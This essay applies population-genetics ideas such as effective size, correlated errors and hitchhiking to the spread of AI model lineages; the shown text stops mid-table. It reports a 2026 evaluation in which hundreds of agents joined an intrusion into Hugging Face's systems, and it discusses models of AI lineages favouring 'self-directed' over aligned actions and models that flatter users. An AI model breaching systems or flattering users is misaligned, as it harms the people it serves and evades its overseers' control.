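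Developers are not interchangeable, because they are known to differ greatly in size, funding and legal obligations. If there are only five, studying each company by name would usually be more informative than treating their decisions as random draws.

### Three published choices of individual

Lo and Zhao assume that the units of computing power in a lineage choose independently between "aligned" actions, which help humans but slow the lineage's growth, and "self-directed" actions, which do neither. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage, and humans can restore the instances that helped them. In their model, selection favours lineages whose instances act helpfully half the time if failures occur in 5% of generations, aligned actions reduce growth by 10%, humans always recognise helpful instances and lineages can't restore themselves.

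They also consider the case where all the instances in a lineage act as one. With the same numbers, complete alignment is then favoured, because a lineage that acted selfishly during a failure would lose everything. But if lineages can restore themselves 30% as well as humans can, the favoured share of helpful actions is about 21% with independent instances and zero with coordinated ones. Treating a lineage as one decision-maker rather than many can therefore change the prediction in either direction.

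Gilestro counts training samples as N, which suits a setup where each generation has one parent model and one child. Counting models would give N = 1, with no shares of different models to drift. If the child learns from 200 samples of the parent's output, N is 200, and drift takes about 140 generations to halve the variety in what the models know. This setup is useful for studying whether a line of models will forget rare knowledge, but not whether one company's model will displace another's.

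*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each run an AI assistant. Each user chooses one of three language models and tells it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants play games in which individual and collective interests conflict. After each round of games, every user compares results with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's combination of model and attitude. The combinations spread through this copying, but the three models themselves do not change.

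Willis and colleagues had each model write 512 strategies as computer programs for each attitude and game. A user who copies a successful assistant's combination of model and attitude draws a new program from the matching set instead of getting that assistant's own program. A single very good program therefore can't spread, although a combination that produces good programs on average can. By the end, between 81% and 91% of users in groups of 64 had selfish assistants, depending on the game, compared with 44% to 82% in groups of four.

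The users' copying rule also determines Ne. If everyone does equally well, each user keeps their old combination with probability ½ and otherwise copies a random user's, so σ² is about 0.75 and Ne is about 680. Ne exceeds the actual number of users, 512, because so many of them keep their combinations. Results are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.003 between two combinations gives the better one an advantage of about 1/680. Much smaller gaps would have little influence compared with chance.

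These studies address different questions (how lineages grow, what models remember and which assistants people choose), so they don't contradict each other. Using N from one study to answer another's question would be a mistake.

### The unit depends on the trait

Suppose an AI system flatters its users. Training may have put the habit in its weights, or the habit may come from a prompt that tells the system to be encouraging, or from an agent's saved notes about a user who enjoys praise. The developer may also have a policy of rewarding models for high user ratings, which makes each new model flatter people even if it inherits no weights from the old one. The table gives a suitable unit for each case.

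| Where the trait is | What to count | What counts as a birth |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stored models that people might deploy or modify | Someone adopts the model or makes a derivative |
| Prompt | People or companies that choose their own prompts | Someone copies another's prompt |
| Agent's memory | Agents with saved memories | Someone starts a new agent from an old one's memory |
| Company policy | Developers | A developer adopts another's policy |

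The same system can appear in all four rows, with a different N in each. A company might run 10,000 agents that share one model and one prompt but have separate memories. For a habit stored in the weights or the prompt, the agents together add only one to N. For a habit stored in the memories, they may add 10,000, provided that new agents inherit memories from old ones. If the company deletes every memory at the end of the job, the memories don't evolve.

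Instances are thus a reasonable unit for traits in memory, where each agent has something of its own to pass on. Agents can differ considerably. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. If they all had the same weights, something else must have determined which ones joined in, such as their instructions or what each had seen. Those differences would be heritable only if someone saved them and passed them on.

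The choice of unit also changes the length of a generation. Clarke (2010) points out in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* that "generation" has a meaning only once the individuals are defined. A session may last an hour, and a model may last six months. Substantial drift takes on the order of Ne generations, so 10,000 hour-long sessions that copied one another at random would drift substantially in about fourteen months. Five models with six-month generations would take about two and a half years, so the sessions would drift faster in calendar time despite their far larger Ne.

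### Current counts

The largest reported groups of cooperating agents contain thousands of instances. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If the agents shared a base model, they belonged to a single lineage.

For public models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* has the most detailed figures, based on 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download of each model per user per day. Its main analysis includes only downloads within a year of a model's release, because old models attract many automatic downloads. For example, the automated tests for a popular program that runs language models download OPT-125M, a small model hardly anyone uses, every time they run.

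| Account that published the model | Share of downloads, models released August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|
| LM Studio community | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek | 9.6% |
| Comfy | 5.4% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.6% |

No single model had more than 2.8% of these downloads. But the leading account, LM Studio community, mostly republishes other organisations' models in quantised form, so the table lists publishers rather than developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also gives counts that credit each download to the original base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. By 2025, developers outside the top twenty had more than half, even when downloads of derivatives were credited to their base models.

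The method probably makes use look more dispersed than it is. It counts a derivative with no documented parent as a separate root, and it credits a merged model only to the first parent listed. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of instances, since one downloaded file may run on a thousand servers or never run at all. The figures also can't show how concentrated AI use is as a whole, because they exclude closed models, which run only on servers that their developers control or approve.

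### The effective number of lineages

Suppose that four lineages account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of all running instances. The chance that two randomly chosen instances both belong to the first is 0.5 × 0.5, and likewise for the others, so the chance that they share a lineage is

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.365$$

The effective number of lineages is 1/0.365, or about 2.7. Four lineages with these shares are as concentrated as 2.7 equal ones would be. This number depends only on the shares, so it is the same for a hundred thousand instances or a hundred million.

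Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure concentration in markets. One can calculate it for any grouping, and the result depends on the grouping. If one developer made the second and third lineages, the effective number of developers is only 2.2. For the Hugging Face downloads in the table, the shares of the ten largest accounts imply an effective number of publishers between 18 and 22. The effective number of individual models must be at least 35, since no model had more than 2.8% of downloads.

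None of these is an effective population size, because the calculation leaves out how instances replace one another. Suppose the four lineages start with the shares above, and the yearly choice of models works in one of three ways. In the first, long-term contracts keep every lineage's share fixed. In the second, a million users each choose a lineage independently, with probabilities equal to the current shares. In the third, twenty customers of equal size choose independently with the same probabilities, and each uses its chosen lineage for all its instances.

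| Who chooses | Ne | Typical change in the leading lineage's share after one year | Expected chance that two instances share a lineage after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because contracts fix the shares | Infinite | None | 0.365 |
| A million users | 1,000,000 | 0.05 percentage points | 0.365 |
| Twenty large customers | 20 | 11 percentage points | 0.62 |

The effective number of lineages starts at 2.7 in every row. With twenty customers, the chance that two instances belong to different lineages falls by an average of 5% a year, or 1/Ne. After ten years, the expected chance that they belong to the same lineage is 0.62, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.6 lineages. The smallest lineage starts with a single customer and has a 36% chance of disappearing in the first year, even if that customer runs a million instances.

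## How correlation between copies reduces the number of independent draws

The million users in the last example choose their lineages independently, so the leading lineage's share hardly changes. If they all followed the same product ranking, they would tend to switch together, and its share could vary as much as if only a few people were choosing. Similarly, if ten million running copies tend to fail on the same days, their daily failure rate varies far more than if they failed independently.

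The *number of independent draws* is the number of uncorrelated instances whose average would be as variable as that of the real, correlated ones.

### The variance of an average

Suppose that each of N instances produces an outcome with variance σ², such as a test score, and that any two outcomes have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, one adds up all the variances and covariances and divides by N². There are N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, so

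$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of *n* uncorrelated outcomes has variance σ²/*n*. The two variances are equal when

$$n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The N instances count as N independent draws if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. The same variance can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Each outcome can be treated as the sum of a part that all instances share and a part of its own. Adding instances averages away the individual parts, but the variance of the shared part, ρσ², stays the same, so if ρ is positive, *n* never exceeds 1/ρ.

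| Number of instances | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 |

Ten million copies with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and another billion copies would add practically nothing. Such a small correlation is easy to miss because it takes nearly 40,000 paired observations to distinguish it from zero with the usual 95% confidence. Yet in a large population it accounts for almost all of the variability of the average.

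Suppose each of the ten million instances has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that 100,000 fail on average. If they fail independently, the typical deviation from that average is about 315. If failures have a correlation of 0.01 between instances, the typical deviation is about 100,000, as large as the average.

The number of independent draws describes only the variance, and very different patterns of failure can have the same variance. In this example, the failure rate might vary by about one percentage point from day to day, or it might stay almost exactly at 1% except for one day in 10,000, when every instance fails. Both patterns give a correlation of about 0.01 and about 100 independent draws, but anyone planning for a disaster would want to know which one applies.

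The formula also works when some pairs are more correlated than others, as long as all outcomes have the same variance and ρ is the average over all pairs. If instances of the same lineage always did the same thing and different lineages were uncorrelated, the average correlation in a large population would equal the chance that two instances share a lineage, and the number of independent draws would equal the effective number of lineages. Variation among copies within a lineage increases the number of independent draws, while mistakes shared between lineages reduce it.

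### When the outcome is reproduction

One can calculate the number of independent draws for any outcome, including arithmetic mistakes that have no influence on which models people copy, so it is not in itself an effective population size. Correlation affects evolution only when the correlated outcome is the number of copies that each instance, or other chosen unit, leaves behind.

Biologists first studied two extreme cases. In Everett Dempster's 1955 model, all members of a type have the same luck in each generation, as when a drought harms every plant of one variety equally. In John Gillespie's 1974 model, luck is independent between individuals. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, combined the two cases by expressing the variance of a type's average success in terms of the variance of individual success and the correlation between individuals. If a type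 has many members, the variance of its average success is about ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of one individual's success.

This variance lowers long-run growth because reproduction multiplies. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives a simple example. An individual with two offspring, each of which has two, has four grandchildren. An individual with three offspring, each of which has one, has only three grandchildren, although the average number of offspring per generation is two in both cases. If μ is a type's average success and is close to 1, its long-run growth per generation is approximately

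$$\mu - \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2}$$

Suppose that instances of type A leave 1.03 copies on average, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all serve the same industry. Instances of type B leave 1.00 copies on average with the same variance, but their customers are more diverse, and the correlation is 0.01. A's long-run growth is then about 0.98 and B's is about 0.995, so B has the advantage even though A leaves more copies on average. Running more instances of A wouldn't help unless it also lowered the correlation.

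In Gillespie's model, by contrast, the only correlation comes from the chance of picking the same individual twice. Frank shows that the penalty then shrinks to about σ²/N, which is negligible in a large population, so the type with the higher average wins. How much individual instances vary is therefore a poor guide to a lineage's prospects unless we also know how much of that variation they share.

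The formula for long-run growth compares types fairly only when they are about equally common. A rare type suffers less from its own variability because its good and bad years hardly affect the population average its success is measured against. This favours whichever type is rare, but not enough to preserve both types in single-parent populations, where large swings eventually carry one of them to fixation or very close to it.

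Correlated reproduction also changes Ne. As Frank shows, A's share *x* changes in one generation by about *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference between the average success of A and that of B. If all individuals succeed independently, the variance of this change is *x*(1 − *x*)σ²/N, which gives a variance size of N/σ², practically the same as the earlier formula for a population of constant size. If members of the same type have correlated success, both types have the same ρ and σ², and N is very large, the variance size is instead

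$$N_e^{\text{variance}} \approx \frac{1}{2\rho\sigma^2x(1-x)}$$

With a correlation of 0.01 and a variance of 1, Ne is about 200 when the two types are equally common, the sum of 100 independent draws within each type. When A makes up 1% of the population, Ne is about 5,000. The formula uses A's share of the population instead of the headcount, so no single effective size describes the whole process. In *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*, Melbinger and Vergassola (2015) find that fluctuating growth rates greatly shorten the time to fixation even when the competing species are otherwise identical. They suggest this as one reason why the effective sizes geneticists infer from DNA are often far below the headcount.

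Luck that affects both types equally has no such effect. If a recession halves demand for every model, all the numbers fall but the shares stay the same. When the success of A is also correlated with that of B, ρ in the formula should therefore be the correlation within a type minus the correlation between types.

### Lo and Zhao's model of shared failures

The model of aligned and self-directed actions by Lo and Zhao applies this reasoning to lineages that can fail as a whole, for example because of a fault in their shared weights or hardware. Let *p* be the probability of such a shock in each generation, and let *f* be the heritable probability that an instance takes the aligned action. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the numbers of copies that an aligned and a self-directed instance leave in a shock, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ the numbers in a normal generation. The lineage's growth rate is then

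$$I(f) = p\log\bigl[f a_1+(1-f)b_1\bigr]+(1-p)\log\bigl[f a_2+(1-f)b_2\bigr]$$

The logarithms appear because growth is multiplicative. Over many generations, the logarithm of a lineage's size is a sum of contributions from each period, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches the expected value, I(*f*). A lineage with a higher growth rate therefore eventually outnumbers one with a lower rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

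The table shows why selection favours an equal mixture in the earlier example, where shocks occur in 5% of generations. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.8. In a shock, a self-directed instance leaves none and an aligned one leaves 1.

| Share of aligned actions | Average copies per instance | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
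| 0% | 1.90 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.87 | 1.760 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 1.777 |
| 75% | 1.80 | 1.768 |
| 100% | 1.76 | 1.748 |

The fully self-directed lineage has the highest average growth but disappears in the first shock. The fully aligned lineage survives every shock without losses but grows more slowly in the other 95% of generations. A lineage that divides its instances equally between the two behaviors loses half of them in a shock, but it grows faster than the fully aligned lineage in normal times and does better than both other lineages over the long run. Some of its instances are always taking the action that suits the circumstances, so it doesn't need to predict shocks.

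The differences are small, and selection between the lineages is slow. The half-aligned lineage gains about 1.7% per generation on the fully aligned one. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of AI populations after humans stop restricting self-directed systems, the average share of aligned actions took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations, depending on the scenario, to come within five percentage points of its long-run value. With generations of three months to a year, that is at least 150 years. The probability of a shock is unknown because nobody has a record of failures that match the model's definition. If shocks occurred in 0.1% of generations rather than 5%, the favoured share of aligned actions in the example would be 1% rather than 50%.

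### When all the copies act together

The advantage of mixing depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that each lineage is a continuum of instances that choose independently. Under this assumption, exactly half of the instances in a lineage with *f* = 0.5 take the aligned action in every generation, and the only randomness left in the model is whether a shock occurs.

If all the instances act as one instead, *f* is the probability that the whole lineage takes the aligned action, and the growth rate becomes

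$$I(f) = f\bigl[p\log a_1+(1-p)\log a_2\bigr]+(1-f)\bigl[p\log b_1+(1-p)\log b_2\bigr]$$

This is a straight line in *f*, so its highest point is at one of the ends, and a pure type does best unless the two actions give equal growth. Randomising no longer spreads the risk, because all copies in the lineage take the same action in each generation. In the example from the table, a lineage that tossed a coin would die out in the first shock that coincided with a self-directed choice.

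With the numbers above, independent instances keep some alignment until the lineage's capacity for restoration reaches about 53% of the humans'. For coordinated instances the limit is about 16%, and beyond it selection favours zero alignment.

Real lineages probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the number of independent draws roughly indicates when the continuum is a fair approximation. Suppose a lineage consists of equal blocks of instances, and a fair coin toss decides each block's action. With 100 blocks, two random instances have a correlation of about 0.01, and the share of aligned actions lies between 40% and 60% in about 96% of generations. This is close enough to the continuum for most purposes. With two blocks, both choose the self-directed action a quarter of the time, and a shock in such a generation destroys the lineage. The continuum assumption therefore requires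 only dozens of independent decisions, but even a lineage with millions of instances may have fewer.

### Measured correlations between copies of one model

The clearest measurements of correlation between copies come from question answering. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each copy started with $100 and traded in three rounds per question, and the price reflected the bets so far. Each trial had 50 questions.

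The copies' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was correct 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all between 66% and 70% accurate, and Begin and colleagues calculated from the copies' errors that each market had the equivalent of 1.41 to 1.48 independent draws.

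This correlation doesn't require the copies to communicate. If a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the errors of two copies are uncorrelated, and a majority vote among many copies would almost always be right. Another model might always answer the same 70% of questions correctly and get the other 30% wrong, in which case its accuracy is the same, but the correlation between its copies is 1 and voting doesn't help. The correlation thus measures how consistently a model succeeds or fails on particular questions. In the experiment, seeing the market price may have made the copies somewhat more alike, since copies of Llama that answered separately had a correlation of 0.59.

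Begin and colleagues also compared Llama with three other small models (Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4). They tested the effect of *preference optimisation*, a training stage that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, by comparing versions of AllenAI's Tulu 3 models from before and after that stage.

| Agents compared | Error correlation | Independent draws from ten agents |
|---|---|---|
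| Copies of the same model, average of four models | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B before preference optimisation | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference optimisation | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B before preference optimisation | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference optimisation | 0.75 | 1.3 |

Preference optimisation concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so separate copies are more likely to give the same one. It also raised the accuracy of the larger Tulu model from 68% to 78%, so the extra correlation came with better individual performance. Correlation rose even more in another pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64. However, the version without preference optimisation was right only 54% of the time, and a model close to guessing makes nearly random errors, which are hardly correlated.

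A developer can lower the correlation between copies by making their answers more random. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but the copies also answered fewer questions correctly. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy. This raised the number of independent draws from 1.6 to about 2, almost as much as using different models did.

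In the earlier example with four lineages, two random instances share a lineage with probability 0.365. If the correlation is 0.68 within lineages and 0.40 between them, the average over all pairs is about 0.50. A huge population with this average correlation would be equivalent to about two independent draws, although its effective number of lineages is 2.7. Even with an unlimited number of equally common lineages, the number of independent draws could not exceed 2.5.

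These figures may not hold for other tasks or for today's leading systems. The experiments used small models and two-choice questions selected because people often get them wrong. In ordinary use, instances also receive different requests from different users, which probably makes many of their outcomes less correlated than answers to the same question.

### Measured agreement between different models

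Larger models from different developers can also err together. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

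Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error, as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If three forecasters all give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are perfectly correlated even though none of them has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. All three are 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, depending on how the coin lands. Any unpredictable event adds to the correlation in this way.

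Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by looking at which wrong answers models choose. They used multiple-choice test results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
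|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Among wrong answers on Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often, after allowing for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this pattern continues, better models will provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. These percentages are rates of agreement, not values of ρ, so one can't insert them into the formula for independent draws.

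Training a new base model starts a new lineage, but it may not remove a shared error. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by the training data from errors caused by the randomness of a particular training run. Retraining on the same data can correct errors caused by randomness, because another run may turn out better, but it does little to correct errors caused by the data.

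If developers train several hiring models on the same data about 10,000 people, and a small group of qualified people makes up one in 10,000 of the population, there is a 37% chance that the data include no one from that group. All the models may then reject the same qualified applicant, however many times the developers repeat the training. The developers would need data on about 46,000 people to reduce the chance to 1%. Companies that train on much the same internet text may face a similar problem, in which case counting their lineages overstates how independent their models are.

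### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that claims of excessive agreement between models depend on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 9% of questions. If the same 30% of questions are too hard for both models, both will be wrong on 30%. One can describe the second case as strong dependence between the models, or explain all of the agreement by differences in question difficulty.

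Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They applied the model to each answer option separately, so it also allowed for especially tempting wrong answers. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

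A baseline that includes difficulty is problematic because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not appear to be correlated, because the method had classified the questions they all got wrong as hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's, and the correlation reappeared. Shared errors are therefore most difficult to detect when almost every model makes them. For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were really independent. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at, and concluded that some of the excess agreement is real.

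Which baseline to use depends on the purpose. The full correlation is appropriate for predicting whether the majority of a thousand copies will be right, because a question that is hard for all of them produces a wrong majority whatever the reason. Begin and colleagues use it to calculate their number of independent draws, which the criticism leaves largely unaffected. Testing whether models resemble each other because of their common origin requires adjusting for question difficulty, and the evidence for that explanation is then much weaker.

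Anything that affects all models equally, like the recession in the example, leaves their shares unchanged and should be subtracted. Suppose reproductive success had a variance of 0.1 and the same correlations as the small models' answers, 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models. The difference of 0.28 would give an Ne of about 70 for two equally common types, however many copies were running. But these experiments measured answers, and a wrong answer may have little effect on how many copies a model leaves. To find the correlations that matter for evolution, researchers would have to record how many new users, sessions or derivatives each version gains over many periods, and check whether versions of the same type gain and lose them together.

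## Inheritance without recombination and selection on linked traits

Copies of a model gain and lose users together partly because they have the same traits. A company that chooses a model for its coding skill or low price also gets its tone and its tendency to flatter people and refuse certain requests. If the model spreads, these traits spread too, even if nobody chose the model for them.

In species with two parents, *recombination* weakens this effect. Each offspring receives a different mixture of its parents' genes, so a useful gene soon occurs alongside many versions of the other genes. Asexual organisms, which reproduce by copying themselves, don't reshuffle their genes. Janko, Drozd and Eisner (2011), in *Do clones degenerate over time?*, describe the whole genome of such an organism as a single linkage group, meaning that all its genes pass to the offspring as a block. Copying a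 model's weights also passes on everything in them as a block.

*Linked selection* is a change in how common a trait is, caused by selection on other traits inherited with it. It can reduce the effective population size to a tiny fraction of the headcount.

### Hitchhiking

Suppose 10% of the models that people might copy flatter their users, and flattery does not affect which models people choose. One model then becomes so much better at coding that everyone eventually uses it or its descendants. If the improvement was equally likely to occur in any of the models, there is a 10% chance that it occurred in a flattering one and all models in use end up flattering, and a 90% chance that none do.

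Geneticists call such a takeover a *selective sweep* and say the winner's other traits *hitchhike* with the useful one. Flattery's expected share is still 10%, so the sweep doesn't favour it on average. But the variance of the change in that share is *x*(1 − *x*), the same as in a Wright–Fisher population of one. For every trait except coding skill, the sweep has the same effect as a generation in which one individual was everyone's parent, even if there were millions of models.

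Harmful traits can spread this way too. Suppose a model's coding skill lets it leave 1.5 copies for every copy its rivals leave, but its flattery drives away a tenth of its users. It still leaves 1.35 copies for every rival copy, so its share grows from 10% to 90% in about fifteen generations. A model with the same skill and no flattery would beat it, but someone would have to build that model first.

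In bacteria and other organisms that don't recombine, a sweep may eliminate variation on entire chromosomes, according to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*. Some diversity survives if the advantage exists only under certain conditions, as *Probing the ecological and evolutionary history of a thermophilic cyanobacterial population* points out. Similarly, a better coding model may displace other coding models but not the ones people use for translation or companionship.

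### Background selection

Harmful variants can lower the effective size even if none of them spreads. Selection keeps removing the individuals that carry them, along with the rest of those individuals' genomes. Geneticists call the resulting loss of variation *background selection*.

Suppose each offspring gains U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces an individual's number of offspring by a fraction *s*. In every generation, mutation adds U to the average number of harmful mutations per individual and selection lowers that average by a fraction *s*, so it settles at U/*s*. The number per individual follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of individuals with no harmful mutations is $e^{-U/s}$.

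An individual practically never passes on fewer harmful mutations than it has, and its descendants gain more. Lines that start with some harmful mutations therefore stay behind those that start with none, and they eventually die out. Everyone in the distant future will descend from the least burdened individuals alive today, so the effective size is approximately

$$N_e \approx N e^{-U/s}$$

If U is 0.1 and *s* is 0.02, the average individual has five harmful mutations and only 0.67% of individuals have none. A population of 10,000 then has an effective size of about 67. If each mutation were twice as harmful, the effective size would be about 820, because selection would remove the mutations sooner and more individuals would have none.

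Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, compare background selection to a reduction in population size that applies only to genes closely linked to the harmful mutations. In an asexual population, the reduction applies to every gene. In one example, background selection raises the threshold for eliminating harmful variants, 1/Ne, from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, call this threshold the "drift barrier".

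Something similar could happen among public models if fine-tuning often introduces small defects and people avoid building on defective models. Nobody has measured the equivalents of U and *s*. Engineers can also weaken the effect by repairing a known defect or going back to an older version.

### Muller's ratchet and model collapse

The formula for background selection assumes that the least burdened class never dies out. A class of 67 individuals might die out by chance, and in a population of 100 the expected size of the class is less than one. Once the class is gone, the best remaining individuals have one harmful mutation each, and their descendants can't get rid of it without a rare reverse mutation. Chance can then eliminate this class as well. Geneticists call this *Muller's ratchet*. In the example, each turn of the ratchet lowers reproductive success by 2%. Recombination can reverse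 the damage, because two parents with different harmful mutations can have offspring with neither.

The biological evidence for such decay is mixed. Janko and colleagues cite studies in which asexual water fleas and snails accumulated protein-changing mutations faster than their sexual relatives, but many other studies found no greater burden in asexual organisms. Most asexual lineages are also young. Biologists often take this as a sign of deterioration, but drift alone would also eliminate old clones if sexual ancestors kept producing new ones. In DNA sequences, Janko and colleagues did find signs of selection against older clones, although existing models fit the data poorly. Similarly, an AI model that disappears after a year hasn't necessarily deteriorated, since newer models may have replaced it.

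*Model collapse* is the loss of knowledge and variety in models that repeatedly learn from earlier models' output. Gilestro compares it to Muller's ratchet. In a simulation, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as its new standard never recovered the items it had lost. These losses came from drift, whereas Muller's ratchet is driven by the accumulation of harmful mutations, so Gilestro claims only that the simulation reproduces the ratchet's irreversibility. The loss is irreversible only if every copy is lost, and a developer that keeps its older models can go back to them.

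### Competing improvements

Useful variants can also hinder each other's spread. Suppose one derivative of a model becomes better at coding and another becomes cheaper to run. Recombination would let a later model inherit both improvements. Without it, the derivatives compete, and if one takes over, the other's improvement is lost until someone makes it again. Geneticists call this competition *clonal interference*.

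In 1998, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski analysed competition between useful mutations of different strengths, where a strong mutation can displace a weaker one that is still spreading. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, concentrated on the case where a lineage gains a second or third useful mutation before the first has taken over. To isolate this effect, they assumed that every useful mutation gives the same advantage, *s*. U<sub>b</sub> is the average number of new useful mutations per individual per generation.

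A population of N individuals then produces N × U<sub>b</sub> useful mutations per generation. In Desai and Fisher's model, each has a probability of about *s* of surviving the early period when it is rare and could easily vanish. A successful mutation therefore appears about every 1/(NU<sub>b</sub>*s*) generations and takes about ln(N*s*)/*s* generations to become common. If successful mutations appear so rarely that each can take over before the next arrives, average reproductive success rises at a speed of

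$$v = N U_b s^2$$

Doubling the population doubles this speed. In a large population, however, new successful mutations appear long before the earlier ones have spread. The future then depends on a few individuals at the front, who have more useful mutations than average. A mutation that occurs in anyone else is almost always wasted, because descendants of the front-runners will eventually replace everyone. Increasing N mainly lengthens the time that the front-runners' descendants need to take over, which allows the front to get further ahead. Desai and Fisher's approximate result is

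$$v \approx \frac{2s^2\ln(Ns)}{\ln^2(s/U_b)}$$

The table shows the difference for an advantage of 1% and one useful mutation per million individuals in each generation.

| Population size | Average time between lasting improvements if they did not compete | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
| 10 million | 10 generations | About 370 generations |
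| 10 billion | 0.01 generations | About 230 generations |

Increasing the population a thousandfold, from 10 million to 10 billion, makes it adapt only 1.6 times as fast.

Treating such a population as infinite leads to the absurd prediction that adaptation speeds up without limit. This happens because deterministic equations allow a tiny fraction of an individual to have a very rare combination of useful mutations, and that fraction then grows exponentially with no risk of dying out.

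If AI models followed the same rules, making many more derivatives would speed up improvement only slightly. But the theory assumes that mutations occur at random throughout the population, whereas engineers can concentrate on the best available model. They can also read about an improvement in one lineage and reproduce it in another. This probably wastes much less effort, although nobody has measured how much less.

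### Genetic draft

The number of individuals varies by more than twenty orders of magnitude between species, but genetic diversity varies far less. As Casillas and Barbadilla explain, biologists proposed hitchhiking partly to account for this mismatch. In *The neutral theory in an infinite population*, Gillespie (2000) showed that repeated sweeps cause random changes in linked traits that resemble drift, even in an infinite population. He named this effect *genetic draft*, and in 2001 he questioned whether a population's size matters much to its evolution.

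For asexual inheritance, a simple calculation shows how draft works. Let *r* be the probability of a sweep in each generation, and suppose that sweeps are quick compared with the time between them. Drift reduces the chance that two random individuals differ by an average of 1/N per generation. A sweep reduces it to zero, so sweeps add an average reduction of *r* per generation. The effective size is then

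$$N_e \approx \frac{1}{1/N + r}$$

With one sweep every 50 generations, Ne is about 50 whether the population has a million members or a billion.

A larger population also has more useful mutations and therefore more sweeps. With the mutation rate and advantage from the previous table, *r* is *N*U<sub>b</sub>*s*, and the effective size rises and then falls as *N* grows.

| Population size | Average time between sweeps | Effective size |
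|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 40,000 generations | 2,350 |
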